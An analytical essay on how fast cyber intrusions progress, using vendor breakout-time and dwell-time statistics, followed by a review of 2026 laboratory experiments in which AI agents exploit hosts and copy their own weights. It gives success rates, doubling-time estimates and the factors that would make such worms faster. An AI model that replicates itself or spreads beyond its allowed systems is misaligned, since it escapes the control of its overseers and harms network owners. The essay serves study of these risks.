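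The agreement on 2024 may be weaker confirmation than it seems, because the fastest breakout that ReliaQuest recorded that year took 27 minutes, more than 30 times as long as CrowdStrike's 51 seconds. A mean of 48 minutes with nothing below 27 is odd, because in the simple model about 43 percent of intrusions would be faster than that. Either ReliaQuest timed only a few intrusions, or in practice it marks the start or end of a breakout differently from CrowdStrike.

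ReliaQuest said its 2024 average was 22 percent shorter than its 2023 average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to 18 Minutes*. That implies about 62 minutes for 2023, which also matches CrowdStrike's figure for that year. The two companies may have got the same result two years running, or ReliaQuest may have used CrowdStrike's number as its baseline.

The same article reports an average of 18 minutes for June to August 2025, much lower than ReliaQuest's average for the whole year. If incidents were spread evenly over the year, the other nine months must have averaged about 39 minutes. The low summer average doesn't necessarily mean that breakout times are falling.

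Sophos (2025), another security company, found a median of 11 hours between an intruder's first action and their first attempt on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records an organisation's accounts and what each may do. At Alder Freight, the invented haulage firm, that attempt would be the attack on the server that managed the staff accounts. Sophos's 11 hours and CrowdStrike's 48 minutes can both be right, because an intruder may reach a second machine hours before going after the directory.

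Sophos's measure is more informative about control of a network, because whoever controls the directory can usually give themselves access to everything that relies on it. It measures only the time to an attempt, though Sophos says these attempts often succeed. It is also a median, whereas the other companies report means.

Definitions of breakout vary even in accounts of CrowdStrike's own data. WaterISAC's *Russian Hackers Go from Foothold to Full-on Breach in 19 Minutes* (2019) describes it as either moving to another machine or gaining higher privileges. Intruders often gain privileges before they move, so measuring to whichever came first would give shorter times.

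### Which intrusions the averages leave out

An intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder moved from the first machine to a second and someone observed the move. According to IT World Canada, the 2021 average covers attacks "where such a metric could be derived". It therefore leaves out intruders whom defenders removed from the first machine, and those who stole what they wanted there and left.

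Average breakout time can fall because defenders have improved, even if attackers are no faster. Suppose ten intruders would need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 minutes to break out. If nobody stops them, the mean is 55 minutes. If defenders remove every intruder who is still on the first machine after 50 minutes, only the five fastest break out, and the mean falls to 30. CrowdStrike sells a service that removes intruders this way, so some of the fall in its averages may reflect its own success. Outsiders can't estimate how much without knowing how many intruders its staff stop before breakout, and how soon.

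CrowdStrike also sees mainly its own customers' networks, and not all of those. It reports that intruders increasingly avoid closely watched machines and enter through devices such as gateways, which often have no monitoring software. CrowdStrike may then first notice an intruder on the second or third machine they reach. If it starts timing there, the measured breakout time is too short or describes a later move. Its investigators can sometimes reconstruct the true start from other records, but the published averages don't show how often they do.

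CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both profit when customers worry about speed. ReliaQuest sells AI agents, and it compared its fastest recorded breakout of 2025, four minutes, with the four minutes that defenders supposedly need to contain an attack using such agents. It put the time without automation at 16 hours, up from 6.3 hours a year earlier. Defenders seem unlikely to have slowed down that much in a year.

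But CrowdStrike has also published less alarming numbers. Its average breakout time more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2019, and it reported both increases. When it later limited the measure to criminals, it chose the group that had been slowest in its own ranking. It could have kept reporting on Russia if it had wanted the shortest possible times.

CrowdStrike defended breakout time as a measure in its 2019 post. It acknowledged that individual intrusions vary and that poorly defended networks are quicker to cross, but argued that these differences even out over many industries and regions. It said that averages still give defenders a target, and that breakout time shows a group's skill better than its exploits do, because anyone with enough money can buy an exploit.

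The last argument, that a fast breakout shows skill, is weaker than it was. Criminals called access brokers sell ready-made ways into companies, and CrowdStrike found that their advertisements increased by 50 percent in 2024. A buyer who gets an administrator's password with the purchase can break out quickly without much skill. Breakout time is still a useful guide for defenders, because they have no more time to stop an intruder with a bought password than a skilful one.

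These criticisms matter least for the fastest recorded times, since one correctly timed breakout of 27 seconds is enough to show what attackers can do. The averages are less reliable, and it would not be surprising if a complete sample gave a 2025 average twice the reported 29 minutes. But the fall from nearly ten hours in 2018 is too large for selection alone to explain, particularly since the fastest times have fallen as well.

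### How much of the fall is due to AI?

CrowdStrike said in its 2026 press release that the average breakout time fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks". It mainly supports this with an 89 percent rise in attacks by groups that use AI in 2025, but the number of attacks is only weak evidence of their speed.

There is better evidence of a mechanism by which AI could speed up breakouts. CrowdStrike reports that one criminal group used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster from machines it had broken into, which is part of the work that comes before a breakout. AI may also help attackers get passwords before they break in. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks staff into giving access, rose 442 percent between the first and second halves of 2024, and CrowdStrike attributes the rise to AI-generated impersonation. These attacks then doubled between late 2025 and the first half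 of 2026. If AI makes such calls easier, some of the speed that attackers gain from stolen identities is indirectly due to AI, though people were making these calls long before AI could help.

The timing of the decline counts against AI as the main cause. The average breakout time for criminals fell from nearly ten hours in 2018 to 84 minutes in 2022, or by just under 40 percent a year, and then by 30 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The 40 percent drop in 2025 was faster than in the two years before, as one would expect if AI had begun to matter, but it only matched the earlier pace. This comparison depends heavily on the 2018 figure, which may come from a rather different set of intrusions.

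Changes in how criminals work together could explain part of the early fall in average breakout time. In 2019, Jennifer Ayers of CrowdStrike told TechTarget that some attackers had separate groups for separate jobs, which could cause delays between one group's work and the next. Breakout time includes any delay between the theft of a login and its sale. A second group now often has access within seconds of the first, so that delay has mostly gone, and the average would have fallen even if attackers had not started working faster.

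Other companies don't separate AI from ordinary automation. ReliaQuest says 80 percent of ransomware groups use automation, AI or both, so the figure would be the same even if most of them used only simple scripts. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) lists automation, AI and a more organised criminal industry together, and notes that attackers are mostly using familiar methods faster.

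CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, has explained the 27-second record differently from the press release. At the company's conference in September 2026, he called it "human speed with better tools", according to *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026* (Smith, 2026). He is probably right that people set the record, though he had a reason to make the old record look slow, because he was launching a product against AI agents and then declared that "breakout time is over".

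CrowdStrike already labels some groups as AI-enabled, so it could publish their average breakout time beside everyone else's for the same year. This would help show how much AI has contributed to the fall in breakout time, especially if CrowdStrike separated intrusions that began with an administrator's password from those that didn't. Without that comparison, the most likely explanation is that stolen identities, scripts and quicker cooperation between criminals account for most of the fall up to 2025, and AI for a smaller part.

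Meyers expects breakout times to keep falling, and in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* he said the fastest could eventually take milliseconds. An AI agent that has to work out each step as it goes is unlikely to be that fast soon. One agent that Meyers described in September 2026 ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. A breakout in milliseconds would more likely come from a script that a person or an AI had prepared in advance.

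## Dwell time, hand-off and time to damage

An intruder who has just moved to a second machine has usually done little harm. Theft and encryption come later, after a delay that depends on the intruder's goal and whether anyone notices first. Dwell time, the time from initial access to detection, is the best-documented measure of this longer period. Mandiant has published median dwell times for every year since 2011.

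### Working backwards to the first day

Investigators usually arrive after somebody has found the intruder, so they have to work out when the intrusion began. They follow traces from one compromised machine to earlier ones until they find no more. In a 2025 ransomware case, Mandiant traced the intrusion to a browser session in which somebody had visited a hacked website and downloaded a small malicious program. The investigators used the creation time of the program's file to date the start of the intrusion.

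Investigators often can't trace an intrusion back to its start because the records are gone. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and the monitoring software on individual computers typically keeps detailed records for only 7 to 30 days. Intruders also destroy evidence, sometimes as a side effect of the attack. In one Akira ransomware attack, they encrypted the network logs along with the servers.

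When early records are missing, the oldest surviving trace dates from after the break-in, so the calculated dwell time is too short. This hardly affects a median of 14 days, because a 400-day intrusion that investigators can trace back only 90 days still falls in the longer half. Missing records affect averages of long intrusions much more, such as the 393-day average for the BRICKSTORM backdoor.

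Even when measured correctly, dwell time depends on how long attackers choose to stay hidden as well as on how good defenders are at finding them. Suppose that no company ever detects an intruder by itself. Spies stay for 200 days, until the police call the victim, and extortionists leave a ransom note after five days. If extortion rises from four in ten intrusions to six in ten, the median dwell time falls from 200 days to five, although detection has not improved.

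### Fifteen years of medians

| Year | All intrusions (days) | Victim noticed first (days) | Somebody else told the victim (days) | Share of victims told by somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | Not given | Not given | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 | Not given | Not given | 63% |
| 2013 | 229 | Not given | Not given | 67% |
| 2014 | 205 | Not given | Not given | 69% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 53% |
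| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 38% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 41% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 53% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 41% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 47% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 48% |

(All figures are Mandiant's. The last column counts ransom notes as news from somebody else.)

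Between 2011 and 2023, median dwell time halved about every 27 months. Ransomware may explain part of this, but the median also fell among intrusions that victims found themselves, from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025, and that group excludes cases in which the victim learned of the intrusion from a ransom note. Better detection isn't the only reason for the fall in that group, because intruders who rush are easier to notice, and victims can find an extortionist themselves only before the ransom demand arrives.

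The main change is that victims find out about intrusions sooner, whether they discover them themselves or hear from somebody else. They have not become much more likely to notice first. The share who heard from somebody else dropped sharply in 2012, but since 2015 it has moved between 38 and 63 percent with no clear trend.

### Why the median rose again

Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. These workers earn money for the North Korean state by getting remote jobs under false or stolen identities, so there is no break-in to detect. The median was 122 days for each of these two categories. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

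This explanation fits the rest of the data fairly well. Victims were the first to notice the intrusion in 52 percent of the 2025 cases, up from 43 percent, and they noticed slightly sooner. The median dwell time rose from 6 days to 15 in Asia and the Pacific, but fell by seven days, to 20, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mandiant also suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences, which may be true of the spies.

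A rising median can even be a sign of better detection. If a company finally finds a backdoor that has been there for three years, its security has improved, but the discovery adds a three-year dwell time to that year's figures.

The rise is also small enough to be partly chance. Mandiant's percentages for 2025 fit a total of about 412 intrusions, 54 of them involving ransomware. The share of intrusions that victims discovered within a week fell from 45.1 to 41.5 percent, a difference of about 15 intrusions. With a slightly different set of clients, the median could have been the same as in 2024.

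Detection was slowest when the victim depended on outsiders:

- Victims who noticed the intrusion themselves took a median of 9 days.
- Victims who heard from the attacker, 14 percent of the total, did so after 7 days.
- Victims who heard from another outsider, such as the police or a security company, did so after 25 days (26 on Mandiant's chart). They made up 34 percent.

The 25-day figure and the 11-day figure for 2024 probably count different things, although Mandiant and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) both present the change as a steep rise. In 2024 the median was 10 days when victims noticed first and five when attackers told them. If it had been 11 when anyone else told them, the median for all intrusions would almost certainly have been below 11, yet Mandiant gives it as exactly 11. The 2024 figure therefore seems to include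 ransom notes, which shorten it, while the 2025 figure leaves them out.

### What happens in 22 seconds

Hand-off time has changed much more than dwell time. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of at least 1,300. The measure covers only intrusions in which one group broke in and another took over. These made up 4 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2022 and 9 percent in 2025. If Mandiant conducted about 412 investigations in 2025, the 22-second median is based on fewer than 40 cases.

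Most of the drop comes from a change in how access brokers find clients. Traditionally, a broker would break into many networks, advertise them on criminal forums by industry and revenue, and wait for a buyer. Some extortion groups now advertise for brokers and offer them 20 to 50 percent of the profits. Others work with a regular partner. Either way, the broker knows the client in advance and can install the client's tools during the break-in.

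Mandiant measures hand-off time up to the earliest activity it can attribute to the client, even if no person was involved. The client's first interactive activity, when somebody starts giving commands, is a more important deadline for a defender. In the case that began with a browser session, 70 minutes passed before the broker's malware installed the client's tool, and about 45 more before the client used it. Help Net Security gives 70 minutes for the whole interval. The victim had nearly two hours to remove one infected machine from the network but didn't, and the client went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and deploy ransomware.

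In a post for public-sector customers, Google Cloud argues that the 22-second hand-off makes human-speed triage obsolete. No person can react in 22 seconds, but a defender can still act in time by removing the tool before the client uses it.

Another of Mandiant's cases shows that people can sometimes stop an intrusion even later. A broker infected the same organisation twice, each time through a fake copy of a legitimate program. The broker's first client stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware. While the organisation was recovering, the broker let in a different group, which moved to other machines and created new accounts. The security team, by then on high alert, removed the intruders within two hours of their getting access.

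These partnerships matter most for ransomware. Among the 2025 ransomware cases where Mandiant could tell how the group got in, 30 percent began with another group's earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024.

### How soon the damage comes

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the security company's Unit 42 team handled in over 50 countries. In the fastest cases, attackers went from initial access to stealing data in 72 minutes, four times as fast as a year earlier. According to Sivesind's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026), these cases are the fastest 25 percent of intrusions, and the earlier figure was 285 minutes. This probably means that a quarter of intruders began stealing data within 72 minutes and the rest took longer. Sivesind also mentions simulated AI-assisted attacks that took 25 minutes.

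Real thefts can be much faster than that. The case from CrowdStrike's August report took less than five minutes, but it was a single incident.

All these times end when data starts to leave, but a large theft takes much longer to finish. Copying one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, so a company that notices after three hours may still prevent the theft of most of its files.

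Palo Alto Networks attributes the acceleration to AI. Mandiant, looking mostly at the same period, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames most of them on human and systemic failures. The two views are compatible if AI mainly sped up attacks that would have succeeded anyway. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90 percent of its cases. In many of them, the evidence was in the logs during the attack, but staff had to piece it together from several unconnected systems.

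Ransomware attackers usually take days to get from initial access to encryption. The closest measure of this is Mandiant's median dwell time for ransomware cases in which the attacker notified the victim, which was five days in 2025. That median is probably based on only about 24 cases. The median for all ransomware cases, including those discovered before the attackers announced themselves, was nine days.

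Attackers spend much of that time in the network after they have gained control. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups often gain administrative control of a network within hours, which is consistent with Sophos's median of 11 hours to the first attempt on the server that manages accounts. The groups then have to find and copy valuable data, and locate and destroy the backups.

Mandiant's statistics for 2025 don't support its claim that dwell times in ransomware cases have collapsed from year to year. The share of ransomware intrusions that were discovered within a week fell from 56.5 percent to 48.1 percent. With about 54 cases, that is a difference of four or five intrusions, too few to show a change in either direction.

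Some extortionists now skip encryption and only threaten to publish what they have stolen. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), encryption featured in 78 percent of extortion cases in 2025, down from more than 90 percent in earlier years. Victims whose computers still work may not know of the theft until the thieves contact them. In one campaign against users of Oracle's business software, attackers were breaking into systems by August 2025 and sent their demands in September. If extortion without encryption becomes more common, dwell times could lengthen even as thefts get faster.

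### One intrusion on several clocks

The following timeline for an invented furniture wholesaler uses the published figures as if they all applied to one attack.

| Time | What happens | Figure used |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 09:00 | An employee installs a fake program, which lets a broker in | Initial access |
| 22 seconds later | The broker's malware installs an extortion group's tool | Median hand-off time |
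| 09:29 | The group logs in to a second machine | Mean breakout time, 29 minutes |
| 10:12 | The first customer files leave the network | Fastest quarter of data thefts, 72 minutes |
| 20:00 | The group attacks the server that manages staff accounts | Sophos's median, 11 hours |
| 2 to 14 June | The group copies more files and maps the backups | None |
| Monday 15 June, 09:00 | An administrator notices an account that nobody on the staff created | Median dwell time, 14 days |

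The figures come from different companies and different sets of victims, so few real intrusions would match all of them, but they don't contradict each other. The breakout takes up 29 minutes of the 14 days between initial access and detection, or about 0.14 percent. If the group had broken out in 27 seconds, the dwell time would still have been 14 days.

Halving the dwell time would not have protected the customer files, because the intruders began stealing them on the first morning. The wholesaler would have had to react within 72 minutes to prevent the theft. It could still have saved the backups if it had detected the intrusion after a week, because the intruders had not yet destroyed anything.

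### Fast criminals and slow spies

Mandiant sees attackers diverging in pace, with criminals aiming for immediate impact and spies aiming to stay in the network. This is mostly because they benefit from an intrusion at different times. An extortionist earns nothing until the end, when the victim has a reason to pay, and gets nothing if a defender steps in the day before. A spy can gain new information with each further day of access, and if discovered, mainly loses the access that would have followed.

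Suppose a defender has a 5 percent chance of finding an intruder on any given day. An extortionist who needs five days has a 77 percent chance (0.95^5) of finishing undetected, and one who needs a single day has a 95 percent chance. A spy can expect to stay for about 20 days and would gain little by working faster, but a spy careful enough to cut the daily risk to 1 percent can expect to stay for 100. If the daily risk is constant, the 122-day median for espionage implies a risk of about 0.6 percent a day.

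The real risk of detection varies, because some actions attract far more attention than others. Deleting backups and encrypting servers are among the most conspicuous, so extortionists have good reason to leave them until last and then do them quickly. Afterwards, they want the victim to recover slowly. Mandiant found that when attackers have compromised the system that manages accounts, rebuilding can take weeks instead of days, which puts more pressure on the victim to pay.

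Espionage groups try to stay undetected. One Iranian group that Mandiant investigated kept its access to some organisations for months and to others for more than two years. The Chinese-linked group behind BRICKSTORM collected valid passwords and favoured devices that can't run ordinary monitoring software. As a result, much of its activity could pass for an administrator's.

Criminals can also move slowly when that is profitable. The North Korean IT workers are after money, but it comes as a salary, so they want to stay employed. Mandiant investigated criminals in Asia and the Pacific who studied their victims for months before diverting a payment.

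Spies can also be quick at the start. Russian state groups had the shortest breakout times in CrowdStrike's 2018 ranking, at under 19 minutes. Spreading quickly protects a spy from losing all access if somebody cleans the first machine, but after that the spy has much less reason to hurry. An AI that wanted lasting control of a network would have the same incentives, so a fast breakout would not mean that visible damage was imminent.

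## AI agents that copy themselves: speeds in the laboratory

An AI-driven worm copies itself as Slammer did, but it has to study each host before it can get in, as a human intruder does. Three research teams published experiments on such copying in 2026. In one, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research timed a model that copied itself to three hosts in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. That is almost 400 times as long as Slammer took to double its number of infected hosts. All three teams made the task much easier than it would be on the open internet.

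### Model calls, failed attempts and large files

To attack a host, a language model has to read what the host sends back, choose an action, see what happened and choose again. The worm built by Guan and colleagues took dozens of actions against a typical target, and most actions required about five separate calls to the model. If an attempt takes 40 actions and each call takes ten seconds, the model alone needs 33 minutes. (The 40 and the ten are only illustrative.)

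Many attempts fail, which raises the average time an agent needs to make a copy. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, each new copy takes 1/p attempts on average. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, a model that succeeds a third of the time needs about three times as long per copy as a successful run takes. Failed attempts may be shorter, because the agent gives up early, or longer, because it spends hours repeating a mistake.

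The model itself is also large. It consists of parameters, the numbers set during training, which usually take up half a byte to two bytes each. A copy needs all of them to work independently.

| What the worm sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits | At 10 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 122 billion parameters, one byte each | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
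| Model with 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 72 minutes | 12 hours |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 3 microseconds | 32 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |

(The times assume that nothing else is using the connection.)

The largest of these models is about 300 million times the size of Slammer. An agent can sometimes avoid a slow upload from its own host by downloading the model from a public website instead. The agents tested by Air and colleagues did this in a minority of successful runs, although nobody had suggested it.

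The new host must also be able to run the model, or reach another host that can. Both teams' worms used models that need at least one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, which few laptops, printers or office servers have. Guan and colleagues let infected hosts without a GPU send prompts to a host that had one. Such a host runs the worm's program but not the model, so it cannot keep attacking if it loses contact with every GPU.

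### Seven days on a network of 33 hosts

Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times for seven days each. Every run began with one agent that had no information about the network, and nobody helped it afterwards. On average, the worm started copies of itself on 20.4 of the 33 hosts, or about one new copy every eight hours.

The worm spread steadily at first and then slowed down. At a constant pace, it would have reached half the network after 5.7 days. Since it was faster early on, it must have got there somewhat sooner, perhaps after about five days.

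The worm infected about the same number of new hosts each day even as its copies multiplied, so each copy was infecting fewer. This is unusual for a worm, since ten copies should infect ten times as many hosts a day as one. One likely reason is that 33 hosts are too few to keep twenty agents busy, especially as the copies avoided working on the same host at once. The worm also infected the easy hosts first, after which several agents might try the same difficult host in turn before one succeeded.

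The timings also depend on how the team supplied computing power. All copies of the worm, across several test networks running at once, sent their requests to a shared pool of 30 GPUs. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the worm look faster than one that starts with a single GPU and has to wait for answers. But the pool may also have slowed the worm later, because infecting a host with a GPU added no computing power, whereas in a real attack it would. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm got its own model running on the new host in 22 of 32 attempts.

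Most of the delay seems to have come from errors in carrying out the attacks. The worm correctly identified a host's vulnerability in 82 percent of attempts but gained administrator's rights in only 44 percent. In two-thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable approach but made coding mistakes. With those rights, it started a copy of itself 88 percent of the time, so roughly two attempts in five produced a new copy. The worm used a 2025 model that was small for its time, and a model that was better at programming would presumably waste fewer attempts.

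The counts of infected hosts are fairly trustworthy because the researchers checked the hosts independently. They did not rely on the worm's logs alone, since it sometimes rewrote its own code. They say the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70 percent. The higher figure is the share of the hosts whose vulnerability it had identified.

A real company's network might not fall this quickly. Every host in the test had at least one planted vulnerability, and none ran security software that might have stopped the worm. If only one host in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had no way to tell which, it would have spent most of its time investigating hosts it could not enter. Guan and colleagues also gave the worm no features for hiding from defenders, but this made no difference in the test because nobody was trying to detect it.

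### Flaws disclosed after the model's training

Guan and colleagues also tested their worm on three additional hosts with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about these vulnerabilities while it ran. It gained full control of the hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent.

The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on the three hosts, or 61 percent, compared with 44 percent overall, probably because it had good instructions. For two of the hosts, a single document with publicly available instructions was enough, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. On the third, it succeeded in 13 of 27. The experiment therefore shows that the worm can apply published instructions. It is weaker evidence that the worm could work out how to exploit a new flaw from an announcement alone, and three flaws are a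 small sample.

Following instructions could still make a worm more persistent. The logistic model has a fixed number of vulnerable hosts, but that number can rise for a worm that reads about new flaws, because each disclosure may give it a way into hosts it had failed to enter before.

Guan and colleagues argue that a worm acting within days of a vulnerability's disclosure could outpace most organisations' patching. This is plausible, since WannaCry succeeded 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. Human attackers are often quick too, but time to exploit measures only how soon they make the first attack anywhere. An AI-driven worm would make more difference to how soon the ten-thousandth victim is hit, since human attackers may take weeks to reach a small company.

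### Three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes

Air and colleagues set their agents an easier task. They told each agent which host to attack, gave that host one simple flaw and no defences, and made sure the host could run the model. The table shows how often the agents produced a working copy.

| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 9 | 19% |
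| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own parameters, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Once a downloadable model is as capable as Opus 4.6, it might match Opus's 81 percent success rate when copying itself.

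Leaving out refusals makes some models look more dangerous than they were in the test. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls from 33 percent to 15 percent. The largest Qwen model refused even more often, in 77 of 124 runs. But a refusal probably delays an attacker by only a few seconds, so leaving refusals out is reasonable when estimating speed.

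The models often broke in but failed to copy themselves. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 percent of its runs, but found the files it was supposed to copy in only 26 percent. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 gained control in 81 percent and produced a working copy in 13 percent. An attacker would not have to leave the copying to the model. Guan and colleagues also found copying unreliable at first, and reached their 88 percent only after they gave the worm ready-made tools for it.

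These abilities are recent. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills needed for self-replication and concluded that none posed a credible threat yet, but that they were improving rapidly. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who thought the rate of improvement was the really new part of the Palisade results. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent between two models released nine months apart.

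For the timed chain, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a single prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The researchers ended the experiment after three copies, although the last one was working and could have continued.

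This is a single chain that succeeded at every step. If each step had the 33 percent success rate from the other tests, only about one chain in 27 would get that far. In the tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. Each step used a different kind of flaw, so the decline may not mean that the later copies were less capable.

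The chain's 54 minutes per copy and the eight hours in the Toronto experiment measure different things. The eight hours include failed attempts and the time the worm spent exploring the network and working on hosts it never entered. An agent that starts with its targets identified can skip most of that.

### From replication time to doubling time

Suppose that each copy makes one attempt every τ minutes and succeeds with probability p. After each round, the number of copies has grown by a factor of 1 + p on average, so the doubling time is

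T = τ × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

If every attempt succeeds, T equals τ. With τ at 54 minutes, the formula gives the following times.

| Success rate | Doubling time | Time from one copy to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| 81% | 63 minutes | 10.5 hours |
| 33% | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 19% | 3.6 hours | 36 hours |
| 6% | 10.7 hours | 4.4 days |

At a 33 percent success rate, the worm would take about twice as long to double as WannaCry did worldwide. At 81 percent, it would double slightly faster than WannaCry but still much more slowly than Code Red. Raising the success rate further would not help much, because each copy makes one attempt every 54 minutes, so the worm would take 54 minutes to double even if every attempt succeeded. To make it spread faster, an attacker would have to shorten the attempts or have each copy make several at once.

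The table's least realistic assumption is that every copy always has another suitable target within reach. A company with 1,000 hosts might have 20 with a powerful enough GPU, of which five are vulnerable. A worm that needs a GPU for each copy could make five copies there, probably within a day, and would then have to find a way into another company. It would need 200 such companies to reach 1,000 copies. GPUs are also expensive, so their owners are more likely than most computer owners to notice unauthorized use.

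Three changes could make AI-driven worms faster:

- **Faster inference.** Inference is the work a model does to produce its answers. At a gigabit a second, sending a 54 GB model takes about 7 of the 54 minutes. If everything else went ten times as fast, a copy would take about 12 minutes. In practice the gain would be smaller, because installing software and loading the model take time too.
- **Smaller models.** These are quicker to send, and more hosts can run them. They also tend to make more mistakes, but progress can outweigh size. The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded more often than the older one with 122 billion, although the two ran in different software, which may have affected the result.
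- **Remote inference.** If the model runs somewhere else, a new host needs only a small program, and almost any vulnerable computer will do. The worm then depends on whoever runs the model. A commercial provider can close the account, and computers that the attacker has taken over can be disconnected by their owners.

Only five of the 33 hosts in the Toronto network counted as having a GPU, so without remote inference the worm could have run on at most those five.

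### Fifteen television boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 2026) considers whether a model could spread through internet-connected appliances that are slow but very common, such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. It estimates that the number of copies might double only once every few days. It also warns that such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

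A model divided among small devices can run very slowly. In an experiment described in *Claude团队又搞事*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, researchers bought 15 television boxes for $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment tested whether the hardware could run the model, not whether the model could spread.

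At that speed, the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. The agent that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. If each command took 100 tokens to write, the boxes would need more than three days to write that many commands, not counting the time to read the results. A doubling time of days therefore looks reasonable, or even too short. A model that occupies 15 boxes must also compromise another 15 before a second copy can run.

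Two further experiments tested whether models could do the work of spreading. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get another small model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. In the other, GLM-5.2, a much more capable downloadable model, tried to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other.

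That is 39 of 40 devices, a far higher success rate than in the Palisade tests, but these devices were much easier to get into. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that they accepted connections without a password. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

量子位 also reports the researchers' estimate for a much larger number of television boxes. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of such boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 data-centre GPUs, which would fit in a few racks of servers. At 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be 52,000, so the estimate may assume somewhat faster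 devices.

Infecting the television boxes would also take a long time. Growing from one group of boxes to 133,000 groups takes 17 doublings, or 51 days if each doubling takes three days. Defenders would have weeks to respond, whereas WannaCry infected about 230,000 hosts in seven hours. They might still struggle to use that time, because nobody is responsible for watching most of the boxes and many manufacturers rarely update them.

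Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on their simplified tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They think small models that can spread by copying their own parameters may be possible soon afterwards. In October 2026, small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

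The Palisade results give the forecast some support, since the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from no working copies to 13 percent in one version. But the forecast is about matching a score in a test that removes the hardest obstacles. A small model could reach that score on schedule and still be years from spreading through real appliances, or it could need only a little help to spread, from a person who supplies a way in.

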